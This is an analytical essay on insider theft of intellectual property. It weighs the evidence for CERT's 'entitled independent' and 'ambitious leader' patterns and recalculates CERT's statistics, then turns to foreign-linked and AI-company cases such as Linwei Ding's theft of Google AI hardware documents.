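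Camp agreed to testify against Martin under a plea deal. The jury acquitted Martin on seven counts but convicted him of conspiring to steal trade secrets and to transport stolen property, and of several counts of wire and mail fraud. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2000 in *United States v. Stephen R Martin*. Camp's testimony shows that a recruit can expose the leader too, which CERT's discussion of blackmail leaves out.

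If this is CERT's case, it fits the general idea of gradual commitment better than it fits the sunk cost effect. Moore and colleagues give time spent planning a theft as their example of a sunk cost, but Camp began by looking for a job and had built up only a friendship by the time Martin asked about her employer. Each request was probably easier to grant because she had granted the one before, and she might have lost both the friend and the hope of a job if she had refused.

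*Social Network Dynamics of Insider Threats* (2015), a later preliminary model, gives more attention to relationships like this. It treats obligations, expectations and shared norms as ties between people, and includes the possibility that stronger ties at work make an employee less likely to turn against the organisation. An outsider might more easily win over someone with few such ties. The researchers applied the model to two well-known espionage incidents but cautioned that they could not yet draw firm conclusions.

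Camp's unhappiness also complicates the claim that promised rewards replace dissatisfaction. The appeals court agreed with Dilworth that she was "dissatisfied", and she may be one of the two dissatisfied insiders in CERT's leader cases. Even if she is, her dissatisfaction led her to look for work, which is how Martin found her, so both her dissatisfaction and the promised rewards contributed to the theft.

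### Shaw and Stock's "Machiavellian Leader"

Shaw and Stock call this type of insider the "Machiavellian Leader". They draw on CERT's description, in which he has a specific plan for the information, prepares further ahead than the lone thief, and may set up a business or recruit colleagues before he leaves. They add that he is cool, detached and calculating, unlike the emotional and impulsive disgruntled thief, and more likely to be driven by ambition and greed.

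In Shaw and Stock's account, the leader recruits fellow employees when he lacks the expertise to get what he needs, as well as when he lacks access. This helps explain recruiting in cases where divided access doesn't, since a person may be able to open every file on a product and still be unable to rebuild it alone. Shaw and Stock think his coworkers may be the best source of information about him because he gives few signs of discontent.

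Shaw and Stock warn that an ambitious leader can use a company's referral scheme, which pays staff for suggesting new employees, to bring in people he already trusts. They describe a former computer science professor who hired several of his graduate students to help him build an online share-trading system for a company. Members of the group later conspired to claim the intellectual property rights, refused to hand over code and sabotaged the system. The students seem to have been more loyal to one another than to the company, although the case was as much sabotage and a dispute over ownership as a theft for a new business.

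Shaw and Stock's account of motive doesn't fit CERT's figures well. They describe the leader as ambitious "in addition to" being dissatisfied with his job, but CERT found dissatisfaction in only 10% of these cases. They also don't report any measurements of demeanour, so their description of the leader as cool and calculating seems to rest on their experience as investigators.

The Machiavellian Leader is also a narrower type than CERT's ambitious leader, because he is an employee who steals from his own organisation, while CERT's leader can be an outsider, such as the man who befriended the job-hunter. In that case the outsider was the calculating one, and the job-hunter who took the information was reluctant and easily led, so an employer who watched only for cool, ambitious staff would have missed her.

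Whitty and colleagues tested whether intellectual property thieves in general are Machiavellian, meaning strategic, manipulative and unconcerned about other people. They collected the thieves' quotations from court documents and had GPT-4 score them against items from a personality questionnaire. Only 29 of the 86 cases had enough quotations to use. The average score was 3.82, compared with 3.35 in the general population, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations that is unlikely to be due to chance.

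This is weak support for Shaw and Stock's description. Court documents tend to quote what people said while planning or hiding a crime, which would make almost anyone look manipulative. The population figure was also measured differently, because people normally answer such questionnaires about themselves. A better comparison would use GPT-4 to score quotations from people who had committed other crimes. Whitty and colleagues didn't separate leaders from people who acted alone, so their result can't show that leaders are more Machiavellian than entitled independents.

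## Who is the leader when the theft serves a foreign company or state?

In 12 of CERT's 48 cases, the insider stole to benefit a foreign government or company. Moore and colleagues put all 12 in the ambitious leader pattern, where they make up 57% of the 21 cases. They had done the same in 2009 with nine such cases out of 35. Some of these insiders had a foreign partner who knew what they were doing. The researchers also treated an insider's own wish to contribute to a foreign government or company as "an implicit recruitment of insider help", so a theft could fit the pattern even if nobody had asked the insider for anything.

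### How many of the cases had a leader?

CERT's figures don't settle this, because they don't show how many of the nine insiders with an inside accomplice were also among the 12 recruited by outsiders. If all nine were, then nine of the 21 leader cases had neither an accomplice nor a recruiter, or more if some of the recruits were entitled independents. Having an accomplice also doesn't prove that anyone led, since two colleagues can plan a theft as equals.

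The 12 recruits were probably not the same people as the 12 insiders who helped foreign beneficiaries. The job-hunter who sent documents to a man she had met online was a recruit, but her case appears to have been entirely American. Moore and colleagues nevertheless write that an "influencing individual and motive" acted on the insider in every ambitious leader case, although they identify only a motive in the cases where recruitment was implicit.

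The rule also classifies people differently for the same act. An engineer who takes designs to a new job in Ohio could be an entitled independent, but would count as an ambitious leader if the job were in Osaka. That label would mislead the engineer's original employer, who would expect to find recruits and coordination even though the engineer had acted alone.

### Why CERT grouped them this way

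CERT argues that the foreign country motivates these insiders as a leader's promises motivate other recruits. Moore and colleagues write that the insiders' loyalty to their native country "trumped loyalty to the employer". The insiders wanted to bring something of value to that country, and some hoped to move there.

The 2009 paper contains some evidence for the grouping. None of the nine insiders who stole for a foreign beneficiary showed signs of dissatisfaction, compared with 39% of the entitled independents. If the rate were also 39% among the foreign cases, the chance of finding no dissatisfied person among nine would be about 1%. The foreign cases therefore seem to resemble the other leader cases in this respect, although a contented employee with a good offer from abroad would look the same whether or not he felt any loyalty to the foreign country.

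Moore and colleagues offer much less support for loyalty as the motive. They report no interviews in which these insiders explained their motives, and no statements of patriotism. A person might steal for a company in his native country because he has family there, speaks the language, or knows people who can offer him work.

### Ten cases in 2009

CERT also published two studies devoted to foreign-linked theft in its Spotlight On series. For the earlier one, *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property inside the U.S.*, Spooner, Cappelli and colleagues (2009) searched more than 300 cases in CERT's database and found ten in which someone stole to benefit a foreign entity. They used court documents, Justice Department press releases and media reports. All ten insiders were scientists or computer engineers, and nine were men.

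Four of the ten cases involved a new business abroad that would compete with the victim, and in all four the insider had another insider as an accomplice. In the other six, the insiders either took information to a foreign competitor that had already hired them or agreed to work with one. Only one of these six cases had an inside accomplice. It involved two postdoctoral researchers who planned to develop products with a foreign company.

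That leaves five people who had accepted jobs abroad before leaving and had no known inside accomplice. One of them, an engineer at a semiconductor plant, had exchanged messages with executives at his future employer while he still worked there, so they may have encouraged him. But the basic sequence of job offer, theft and resignation matches CERT's description of entitled independents.

Courts had convicted insiders in five of the ten cases by the time the study appeared. Three cases were awaiting trial, and in another the main suspect had fled while on bail. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the postdoctoral researchers because they had too little evidence that the material was proprietary.

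### Twenty-nine cases in 2013

The later study, *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), is larger and has stricter criteria for including cases. From more than 700 cases, it selected 29 in which the insider had used information technology to steal, the victim was in the United States, the beneficiary was in another country, and the stolen information was neither classified nor export-controlled.

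Men carried out 27 of the thefts. Scientists and engineers made up more than 70% of the insiders, compared with 21% in thefts that benefited domestic organisations, which suggests that foreign beneficiaries mainly wanted technical information. Ten insiders had "senior" or "manager" in their job titles. At least 18 took material both related and unrelated to their own jobs.

Collins and colleagues then classified the cases by the foreign organisation's involvement. They counted a case as externally influenced if the organisation took part in the theft or knew about it, and as internally influenced if the insider approached the organisation and received no apparent help.

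| | Externally influenced | Internally influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 18 | 11 |
| Fitted the entitled independent pattern | 0 | 9 |
| Beneficiary was in the insider's country of birth | 16 | 5 |
| Insider was born in the United States | 0 | 2 |

So CERT had stopped treating every foreign-linked theft as the work of an ambitious leader, although Collins and colleagues don't discuss the change. Their chart shows 19 leader cases and ten independents, while the figures in their text imply 20 and nine. Either way, about a third were independents. If the same proportion held for the 12 cases in the 2011 note, about four would be reclassified as independents, and the 48 cases would go from 27 independents and 21 leaders to about 31 and 17. This estimate is rough because the two studies selected their cases differently.

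Even the 18 externally influenced cases don't all have a clear leader. Foreign organisations started the contact and supplied money or technical means in only six. In the other 12, Collins and colleagues couldn't tell who had approached whom. They classed a case as external if there was some communication but the extent of the influence was unclear.

One of the 18 was a product development director at a manufacturer. On a business trip abroad, a coworker noticed his unusual interest in a foreign competitor. He resigned abruptly a few weeks later, and authorities found his employer's formulas in his luggage as he tried to leave the country. His online profile already named the competitor as his employer. The published summary doesn't describe a request from the competitor or anyone he recruited to help, so he may have been acting alone and taking files to his next job.

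Other results from 2013 support CERT's original grouping. Insiders tried to conceal their actions in 27 of the 29 cases and planned the theft beforehand in 26. Even if the exceptions were all entitled independents, most of the independents must have planned and concealed their thefts. In the 2011 note, however, only 22% of entitled independents used explicit deception. The 2013 measure of concealment is broader because it includes acts such as deleting files, but people who steal for a foreign beneficiary may well behave more like ambitious leaders even when they act alone. They know they are leaving the country, and they may expect a more serious charge if someone catches them before they go.

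### How much more do these thefts cost?

Moore and colleagues estimate that thefts for a foreign beneficiary have, on average, more than four times the financial impact of thefts for a domestic one. Collins and colleagues repeat the figure and give examples of the damage: two cases with losses estimated at over $100 million, the theft of a formula that had cost more than half a billion dollars to develop, and a bankruptcy.

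A few very expensive cases can dominate an average, so an employer can't infer from the ratio what a typical foreign-linked theft costs. One $100 million loss among 12 foreign cases would add more than $8 million to their average. A median would show whether the usual loss is also higher, but CERT doesn't give one for the foreign cases.

Some of the largest estimates are also for losses that didn't happen, or that companies largely prevented. In the 2009 study, a telecommunications company estimated that the release of documents taken by a software engineer would have cost it several hundred million dollars over three years, but customs officers found documents in her luggage before she could board her flight. A researcher at a manufacturing company took information of similar value to a foreign competitor, which cooperated with the authorities and returned it. At the other extreme, the semiconductor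 company didn't think the disclosure of its data had materially affected its business.

There are still good reasons to expect foreign thefts to do more harm on average. Collins and colleagues point out that US authorities may be unable to find or extradite an insider who has left the country, and that a company abroad that receives stolen information has less obligation to return it. A domestic competitor that uses stolen information is subject to US courts.

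### Birthplace and motive

In 22 of the 29 cases, the insider sought to benefit an organisation or government in the country where he was born. But all 29 cases involved theft for a foreign beneficiary, so they don't show whether foreign-born staff are more likely to steal than other staff, which is what an employer would need to know. CERT has no figure for this because it collected no comparison group of foreign-born scientists and engineers who took nothing.

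The table above also counts against implicit recruitment. Only five of the 11 internally influenced insiders helped an organisation in their country of birth, compared with 16 of the 18 externally influenced ones. If loyalty to a native country could take the place of a recruiter, we would expect to see it most clearly in the first group, where nobody outside was involved. The numbers are small, but they suggest that shared origin matters partly because it puts people in contact. An engineer may be easier for a company from his own country to approach, and may also find it easier to get a job there.

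The mix of nationalities in the cases also depends on enforcement. *Insider Threats and Commercial Espionage* (2021), a white paper from INSA, a US intelligence and national security association, reports that more than half of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, the 1996 law against stealing trade secrets, have a link to China. But in 2018 the Justice Department launched a programme to find and prosecute thefts linked to China, so later counts partly reflect where investigators looked. The people indicted under it included Americans as well as Chinese nationals.

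Treating birthplace as evidence of motive can therefore lead an employer to suspect many honest people and overlook thieves born elsewhere. It can also hide the real reason for a theft. One naturalised US citizen in the 2013 study was disgruntled and made more than 15 trips to exchange his employer's information for cash. Because he worked with three executives from a company in his country of birth, his theft could be mistaken for an act of loyalty.

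Most of the thieves in CERT's cases were men, but in InformIT's excerpt from the CERT Guide, the researchers advise managers to focus on the positions at risk and the patterns around the thefts, not on demographic characteristics. The same advice applies to birthplace.

### Four kinds of arrangement

CERT's foreign cases include at least four arrangements: an insider recruits colleagues, an outsider recruits an insider, insiders found a company abroad, and a person acts alone and hopes for a reward. These arrangements differ in who starts the theft and how many people know about it beforehand.

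The insider who recruits colleagues is closest to CERT's definition of an ambitious leader. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Govt Best Practices Guide for Insider Threat* (2024) describes a retired research scientist who recruited former colleagues, still in their jobs, to steal trade secrets for sale overseas. He needed them because he no longer had access himself. The colleagues aren't always willing. In the 2009 study, an engineer who had moved abroad returned to his old employer as a consultant and coerced others into compiling source code, against company policy. He later demonstrated the product to foreign customers as his new employer's work.

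An outside recruiter can be a company, a government or someone acting for either. A senior research engineer in the 2013 study was invited to lecture in his country of birth, and while he was there a company offered him consulting work. Over more than five years, it paid him over $150,000 for his employer's trade secrets, worth an estimated $45 million. His employer found out only when it interviewed one of that company's former workers for a job. The engineer received probation and home detention, and a court fined the company that had paid him more than $4 million. The leader is easy to identify in this case, and the money gave the engineer an obvious motive.

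Governments can recruit more openly. INSA describes China's Thousand Talents Program and more than 200 similar schemes, which pay US-based scientists and engineers for their expertise and research, often without their employers' knowledge. Joining such a scheme isn't itself theft. A senior NASA scientist whom INSA cites pleaded guilty to making false statements about his participation, not to theft.

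A recruited insider can also become a recruiter. According to the FBI's *Insider Threat Brochure*, the Chinese government tasked Chi Mak with acquiring information on specific technologies, and he recruited relatives to carry it to China. A court sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison for crimes that included conspiracy and attempting to violate export control laws, so the 2013 study's rules would probably have excluded him. Either the government or Mak could reasonably be called "the leader", since the government directed him and he directed his family.

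Founders of foreign ventures usually start the scheme themselves and look for backing later. Two senior technical staff at a telecommunications company founded a start-up while still employed there, built a prototype using their employer's information, and then proposed a joint venture to a foreign business. The engineers who stole from four high-tech companies had money from a foreign government and tried to recruit other insiders. Collins and colleagues nevertheless class both cases as internally influenced, though probably among the few such cases they didn't consider entitled independents. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who started an AI company in China while still at Google, is also one of these founders.

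The founders may not need a large organisation. INSA describes two married researchers at an Ohio hospital who pleaded guilty to selling genetic testing kits through a company they had formed in China. INSA attributes their crime to greed. A couple can plan a business at home, where their employer is unlikely to notice, so an employer won't necessarily discover a founder's scheme in the way loop B2 implies.

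A leader is hardest to identify when the insider acts alone. A product engineer at a car manufacturer downloaded design specifications nearly two years before leaving and used them to look for work at competitors. About 18 months later, the engineer accepted a job with an electronics company abroad, and on the last night before leaving took thousands more documents, valued at over $20 million. A foreign employer benefited, but Collins and colleagues found no sign that it helped with the theft. Most of the documents were unrelated to the engineer's job, so a sense of ownership doesn't explain the case well either. The engineer seems to have wanted whatever might be useful to a future employer.

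The insider who passed documents to a foreign competitor for almost two years is harder to classify. She asked for a special project that would widen her access, and within weeks she left the country with a company laptop and many paper and electronic documents.

Moore and colleagues call her the "lead insider", but they don't mention any employees who followed her. If the foreign company asked her for the documents, it was the leader and she was the recruited insider. If she offered them in return for a job, she looks more like an entitled independent who started unusually early. CERT doesn't report who made the first approach or what she expected to receive.

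Her employer might have stopped her without knowing any of this. Employees often ask for interesting projects, and her supervisor may have had no reason to refuse. But the request would have looked very different to someone who knew she was about to leave or was in regular contact with a competitor.

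## How well does the evidence support two patterns?

CERT's main evidence for the two patterns is a table in the 2011 note that compares the two groups on eight features. The percentages differ on all eight, but the groups are so small that a random split of the cases would also produce some differences.

Moore and colleagues did not publish the number of cases behind each percentage or test whether the differences could be due to chance, so the counts and tests below are new calculations from their percentages. The counts are almost certainly right, because combining the two groups reproduces all eight percentages that CERT gives for all 48 cases.

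| Insiders who | Entitled independents (of 27) | Ambitious leader cases (of 21) | Chi-square | Fisher's exact test (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planned the theft more than a month before leaving | 9 | 15 | 6.86 | 0.019 |
| showed signs of dissatisfaction | 9 | 2 | 3.79 | 0.083 |
| started stealing more than a month before leaving | 5 | 9 | 3.39 | 0.109 |
| had helped to develop what they took | 10 | 13 | 2.93 | 0.145 |
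| used explicit deception | 6 | 9 | 2.34 | 0.209 |
| stole within their area of responsibility | 20 | 18 | 0.97 | 0.478 |
| stole within a month of resigning | 14 | 13 | 0.49 | 0.565 |
| had signed an IP agreement | 11 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.771 |

### Only planning clearly separates the groups

The chi-square test compares the actual counts with those we would expect if the two groups were alike. Half of the 48 insiders planned the theft more than a month before leaving, so we would expect half of each group to have done so, or 13.5 independents and 10.5 leaders. The actual counts were 9 and 15, each 4.5 away from the expected number. For each group, the test squares the gap and divides it by the expected number, both for those who planned that early and for those who didn't. The four results add up to 6.86. If the groups were alike, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, which is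 the usual cut-off for calling a difference statistically significant.

Planning is the only feature above the cut-off. Dissatisfaction falls just short, and the last three features in the table differ by no more than we would expect from chance.

Chi-square is an approximation, and it becomes less reliable when expected counts are small, such as the 4.8 dissatisfied people expected in the leader group. Fisher's exact test avoids this problem by calculating the probability of every possible way of dividing the 24 planners between groups of 27 and 21. If the groups were alike, a division at least as unlikely as the real one would occur 1.9% of the time. For dissatisfaction the figure is 8.3%, which is further from statistical significance than the chi-square result.

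Running eight tests also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be about 34%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.625% here, or a chi-square value of about 7.48. Planning misses this cut-off on either test. The correction is strict, particularly when features are related, as planning early and stealing early are. CERT had already singled out planning in 2009, which could be a reason not to apply the correction to it if the 2011 cases were new. But they probably include most of the 2009 cases, so they aren't a fresh test of the idea.

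The other seven features may still differ between the two groups, but there are too few cases to say much. If the true rates of dissatisfaction were 33% and 10%, a study of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Even for planning, the gap of 38 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 64.

The planning result also depends on CERT's decision to count every theft for a foreign beneficiary as a leader case. By the 2013 study's standard, about four of those 12 cases would be entitled independents. If all four involved planning more than a month ahead, reclassifying them would reduce the chi-square value for planning from 6.86 to 2.3. If only three did, the value would be 4.5, still above the uncorrected cut-off. If none of the four was dissatisfied, as seems likely from the 2009 cases, the value for dissatisfaction would fall to 1.9.

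### Planning is partly built into the definition

An ambitious leader has to recruit people before the theft, and recruiting them takes planning. If researchers group thefts by whether they involved recruitment, the group with recruitment will contain more planning because of how it was defined. Moore and colleagues acknowledged this in 2009, when they wrote that the leader cases involved recruitment "by definition" and therefore more planning. The 2011 note leaves out the words "by definition."

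Recruitment can't explain the whole difference, since some of the planning consisted of setting up a business or coordinating with a competitor. But those activities may have affected the sorting too, because the researchers knew the facts of each case when they sorted it. They would presumably have classed a man who spent six months setting up a rival company as an ambitious leader partly because he had planned so much. To avoid this, one person could sort the cases from summaries that left out any planning, and another could count the planners without knowing how the first had sorted them. CERT doesn't report doing this, or checking how often two people sorting the cases separately would agree.

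A more basic problem is that the table could look this way even if most insiders fell somewhere between the two patterns. If we divided a crowd into tall and short people, the tall ones would weigh more and have bigger feet, even though most people in the crowd would be close to the middle. CERT would need to show that its features go together within individual cases and that in-between cases are uncommon. Statistical methods can test for this, such as latent class analysis, which looks for groups in the data without assigning cases to them in advance. But these methods require knowing which features each of the 48 insiders had, and CERT published only the totals. Forty-eight cases would probably be too few anyway.

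The differences also changed as CERT added cases. In 2009, 39% of the entitled independents and 6% of the leaders were dissatisfied, but by 2011 that gap had narrowed from 33 percentage points to 24. The share of leaders who planned more than a month ahead fell from 84% to 71%, while the share who used deception rose from 34% to 43%. Patterns that researchers notice in a small set of cases often weaken in a larger one, because part of the original pattern was chance. The declines may also have happened because CERT readmitted some insiders who sold information.

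Access to the stolen material might have separated the two groups better than most of the eight features did. In CERT's account, entitled independents usually have access to what they want to steal, while leaders often don't. The 2011 table doesn't include access, and the note gives a figure only for the leaders. The 2009 paper covers both groups, but its figures for leaders conflict. It reports that 67% of the independents had full access to what they stole, but it gives the share of leaders without full access as 55% in one place and 69% in another. With about 18 independents and 17 leaders, the higher figure would put the difference a little above the cut-off of 3.84, and the lower one well below it.

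### Who steals their own work?

In the table, ambitious leaders were more likely than entitled independents to steal from their own area and to take work they had helped to develop, the opposite of what CERT hypothesized. Only 23 of the 48 thieves had helped to develop what they took, although CERT expected, as part of the same hypothesis, that thieves usually would have.

Neither difference is statistically significant, so we can't conclude that leaders are more likely to steal their own work. But CERT's data doesn't support the idea that independents are more likely to do so, which matters because the model attributes their behaviour to their attachment to what they have made.

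The hypothesis doesn't seem to come from the earlier paper. In 2009, Moore and colleagues wrote that almost all the thieves in both groups had stolen within their own area, and that about half the independents and over half the leaders had helped to develop the material. They took this as a strong sign that the leaders felt entitled too. But the same paper's conclusion gives overall figures of 74% for stealing within their own area and 41% for helping to develop the material. The first figure should be well above 74% if it was true of almost everyone in both groups.

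Moore and colleagues may have meant that independents are more likely to take only their own work, which the table doesn't measure. It counts any insider who took something from his own area, so a leader who stole his own designs and a colleague's counts the same as an independent who stole only his own. The claim might well be true, and it would fit CERT's view that leaders recruit because they want material they can't reach, but CERT would have to count the insiders who took only their own work separately to find out.

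### What prosecuted cases can't show

Significance tests assume that the cases are a random sample from a population. CERT's cases aren't, because they include only prosecuted thefts, and Moore and colleagues accept that their findings "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence". Even a very small p-value would therefore support conclusions about prosecuted thefts at most.

Many cases are probably missing. In a 2010 survey that CERT ran with Deloitte, the US Secret Service and *CSO Magazine*, organisations said they had handled 72% of insider events internally, without taking legal action or involving the police. That figure covers all insider events, not only intellectual property theft, and it can't include thefts that nobody noticed.

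The missing cases matter more because companies probably don't report both patterns equally often. A company that finds a departing programmer with some of his old code may just ask for it back, but it would be more likely to call the police about a group of employees setting up a rival with foreign money. Suppose, to use invented rates, that prosecutors took up one leader case in four but only one independent case in 20. CERT's 21 leaders and 27 independents would then represent 84 and 540 thefts. So an employer can't tell from the roughly even split in CERT's cases which pattern is more common.

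The choice of which cases to prosecute could also create or hide differences between the groups. Prosecutors have to prove intent, and evidence of lies and long preparation helps them do it. They might pass over a lone thief who hadn't lied but charge a leader who hadn't lied either, because the leader's messages to recruits showed his intent. In that case, deception would be less common among all lone thieves than among the 27 whom CERT studied, and the real difference between the patterns would be larger than it appears in the table.

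Moore and colleagues wanted to test their hypotheses on random samples from larger populations. They also pointed out that studies that follow employees forward in time will always be difficult, because so few people steal. If one employee in 1,000 stole intellectual property each year, researchers would have to follow 48,000 people for a year to see 48 thefts.

### CERT's study of 50 incidents

Hanley, Dean and colleagues (2011), in *An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases*, examined what insiders took and how it left the organisation. From the 64 intellectual property thefts then in CERT's database, they selected 50 that would probably have left traces a monitoring system could detect. They say the results support the 2009 paper's behavioural findings "at multiple points".

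Most of that support concerns insider theft in general. Men made up 94% of the thieves in Hanley and colleagues' study and 91% in the 2009 paper, and in both studies most held technical positions. But Hanley and colleagues didn't sort their cases into entitled independents and ambitious leaders, so the results can't show whether the division is sound. Both studies also drew their cases from the same database. If all 35 cases from the 2009 paper were among the 64, at least 21 of them must also be among the 50, which would make some agreement inevitable.

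The study does offer some new support for the idea of entitlement. In the ten cases where insiders targeted source code, confusion about who owned it was common, and Hanley and colleagues report that insiders often claimed to feel that the code they had written was theirs. In one case, two contract software developers told a company that certain programs belonged to them and that it must stop using them. The company kept using the programs. It also failed to end the developers' access when their contracts finished, and they took the source code.

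These two behaved much as loop R2 would predict, because they claimed the programs as their own work. But they acted together, and the published summary mentions no leader, new employer or competing product. The entitled independent pattern explains their motive but not why they acted together. They may simply have had the same grievance.

Reported rates of deception also depend heavily on what researchers count. Hanley and colleagues found clear information about concealment in only six of 50 cases, or 12%. Moore and colleagues found explicit deception in 31% of their cases a few months later, and the 2013 study of foreign-linked theft found attempts at concealment in 27 of 29 cases, or 93%. The studies also covered different cases, but a feature whose rate can vary this much is a weak basis for separating two groups.

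The figures in Shaw and Stock's review almost certainly describe the same thefts as the 50-incident study, so they can't be counted as further confirmation of CERT's work. The review was based on existing research, and Infosecurity Magazine listed its percentages for six kinds of stolen material, from trade secrets at 52% to business plans at 6%. All six are identical to those in the 50-incident study.

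### Many pathways or two patterns?

The 2024 study by Whitty and colleagues is a better check on CERT's account because it used its own set of 86 court cases. The researchers found the cases by searching news reports and the US Justice Department's website, then used court documents to list what happened in each. They identified 41 kinds of behaviour or event, such as travelling overseas, recruiting an accomplice or starting a new organisation.

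Whitty and colleagues then used behaviour sequence analysis, which counts how often one event directly follows another and compares this with the number expected by chance. Insiders travelled abroad directly after contacting a competitor in four cases, which is more often than expected, but the reverse order appeared in five. In four cases they contacted a competitor directly after looking for another job, and in three they hid a conflict of interest directly after contacting a competitor. The researchers conclude that there are many routes to a theft and that people often repeat steps.

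The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. With 41 kinds of event there are 1,681 possible pairs, including an event followed by itself, and some are bound to occur three or four times by chance. The method also covers only pairs. Whitty and colleagues point out that even if travel often follows contact with a competitor, and a presentation often follows travel, this doesn't show that any one person did all three. The study therefore doesn't show how many complete pathways there are, or whether they fall into groups.

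Some of its other findings are harder to reconcile with CERT's patterns. In many cases the insider stayed with the organisation and kept stealing after the first theft, whereas fewer than a third of CERT's 48 insiders continued for more than a month. Another group of insiders took a job in order to steal. CERT's model of the entitled independent can't account for them, because they planned to steal before they had worked on anything they could come to think of as theirs. They could be recruited insiders if somebody had sent them. Whitty and colleagues don't say how many insiders were in either group, so it is hard to know how common these cases are.

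They also report that the thieves came across as charming and manipulative, not disgruntled. Their evidence doesn't rule out disgruntlement, because they measured only Machiavellianism and did not examine stress or problems at work. A charming person can also be angry about a missed promotion. Still, their claim is consistent with CERT's finding that 37 of the 48 thieves had shown no signs of dissatisfaction.

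Oklahoma State University's *Malicious insiders may want to sabotage your business* (2016) gives almost the opposite impression. Researchers David Biros and Peter Liang used text-mining software on accounts of more than 133 cases and found that a "vast majority" of offenders were disgruntled, narcissistic and antisocial. Their cases covered insider crime in general, including sabotage, which would raise the share of disgruntled offenders. But that can't fully explain the result, since the Software Engineering Institute found signs of disgruntlement in only 4.6% of about 1,100 insiders, saboteurs included. The text-mining results may partly reflect how people describe someone after they know he has committed a crime.

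CERT had already described two pathways to theft, and its researchers knew that the details varied within each, although Whitty and colleagues present their results as a correction to the view that there is only one. A more relevant test would compare the sequences of events in thefts with and without accomplices. The study doesn't make this comparison, though its 86 cases would probably allow it, because recruiting an accomplice is one of the 41 events.

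### Typologies from other data

*Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (Whitty, 2018) describes 99 insider attacks in the United Kingdom. Whitty interviewed investigators, managers and coworkers who had known the insiders, so the study didn't depend on court records. She found several types besides the disgruntled employee, including "the show off", "the career criminal" and "the addict". She also found, again, more than one pathway. The attacks included more than intellectual property theft, so the extra types may mostly come from fraud or sabotage cases.

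*Malicious Insider Threat Types* (Hofmeier, Haunschild and Lechner, 2023), a German study, used a different method and came closer to the two patterns. The researchers interviewed 13 experts and collected 21 attack scenarios. They got another 40 from a board game in which teams invented an insider and an attack, then scored one another on plausibility. One researcher sorted the scenarios into types, and a second went through them in a different order to check that each fit a type. They ended up with eleven types of malicious insider.

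One of Hofmeier and colleagues' eleven types takes data to a competitor when he changes jobs, usually as a single act and for personal gain. This is close to the entitled independent, although they also mention revenge and curiosity as motives and don't require a sense of ownership. Outsiders recruit two other types, one for a company and the other for a state. These resemble CERT's recruited insiders, but CERT places both in the leader pattern. Another type sells intellectual property on black markets. None of the eleven is an employee who recruits his colleagues.

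People working from different material also arrived at a lone leaver and a recruited insider, which gives CERT's two patterns some support. But about two thirds of the scenarios were fictional and the game rewarded plausibility, so the types reflect what players and experts consider likely, which may not be what happens most often. The researchers also built their analysis scheme from earlier work, including the CERT Guide and an article by Shaw, so their categories weren't entirely independent of it. If they are right to separate companies, states and black markets, two patterns may be too few.

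None of these later studies sorted a new set of thieves into entitled independents and ambitious leaders. They show that thieves vary more than CERT's diagrams suggest, but they don't show whether the division would fit other cases.

### The case for using the models anyway

Moore and colleagues called their models of the two patterns preliminary, listed their conclusions as hypotheses and asked other researchers to test them. They wrote that the main purpose was to help people understand a complicated threat. They also found the diagrams useful in their own discussions, because the psychologists and the security specialists had something concrete to disagree about.

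By that standard, the models don't need to pass a significance test. Whether a thief had accomplices matters in practice to an employer, even if thefts with and without them turn out to be otherwise alike. A company investigating a departing engineer can use the leader model as a reminder to ask who else knew. The loops also suggest things an employer could check that a percentage in a table wouldn't, such as whether staff understand who owns their work.

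This defence is weaker when people use the models to make predictions. For example, a manager who expects lone thieves to be visibly unhappy will probably overlook most of them. Moore and colleagues themselves cautioned that research on insiders had to overcome serious problems with its data and methods before it could be a sound basis for policy.

They still drew one practical conclusion about the difference between the patterns, that employers have many more chances to detect an ambitious leader than an entitled independent before the theft. Loop B2 gives a sensible reason for this. But CERT reports warning signs in all 21 leader cases without saying how many of the 27 independents showed any, so its figures can't confirm that leaders are easier to detect.

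## Which pattern do the known AI company cases follow?

Cases at AI companies provide a new but small test of CERT's two patterns, and few of the accusations have led to a conviction. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in January 2026. Anthony Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to taking a trade secret from Google's self-driving car project. xAI's claims against its former engineer Xuechen Li and Apple's claims against OpenAI are unproven, and the defendants deny them.

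Ding's case has the fullest public record. The table compares it with CERT's patterns. Some of the details come from his indictment and are prosecutors' allegations.

| | Ding's case | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| What he took | documents on Google's AI supercomputers | either pattern |
| Authorship | some of it close to his own work, much of it not | neither clearly |
| Planning | began copying 19 months before he resigned | ambitious leader |
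| Deception | hid two outside jobs and allegedly signed a false statement | ambitious leader |
| Recruits | none known to have helped with the copying | entitled independent |
| Beneficiary | himself and a company he was founding in China | ambitious leader |
| Timing | most copying ended almost eight months before he resigned | ambitious leader |

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), the jury found that he stole trade secrets about the chips Google designs for AI, its systems for connecting other companies' chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer, and a network card designed for these machines. This know-how would help someone build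 a computer for training large models, but it doesn't include a model.

Reports of how much he took vary because they count different things. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the total he transferred at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The trial concerned only 105 documents, which prosecutors sorted into seven categories of trade secret. The Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000 pages probably refers to that smaller set.

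Ding had helped build part of what these documents described. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes his job as developing software that let graphics processing units, which Google bought from another company, run AI work efficiently. But he also took detailed specifications for chips Google designed itself, so a sense of authorship can't easily explain the whole theft.

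In December 2023 a Google investigator asked Ding about files he had recently uploaded to a personal account, and he allegedly replied that he wanted them as evidence of the work he had done. An entitled independent might say this, but so might anyone who needed an innocent reason for having the files. Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman in effect attributed the theft to ambition when she told the jury that Ding wanted "more from himself than what his knowledge and experience could get him".

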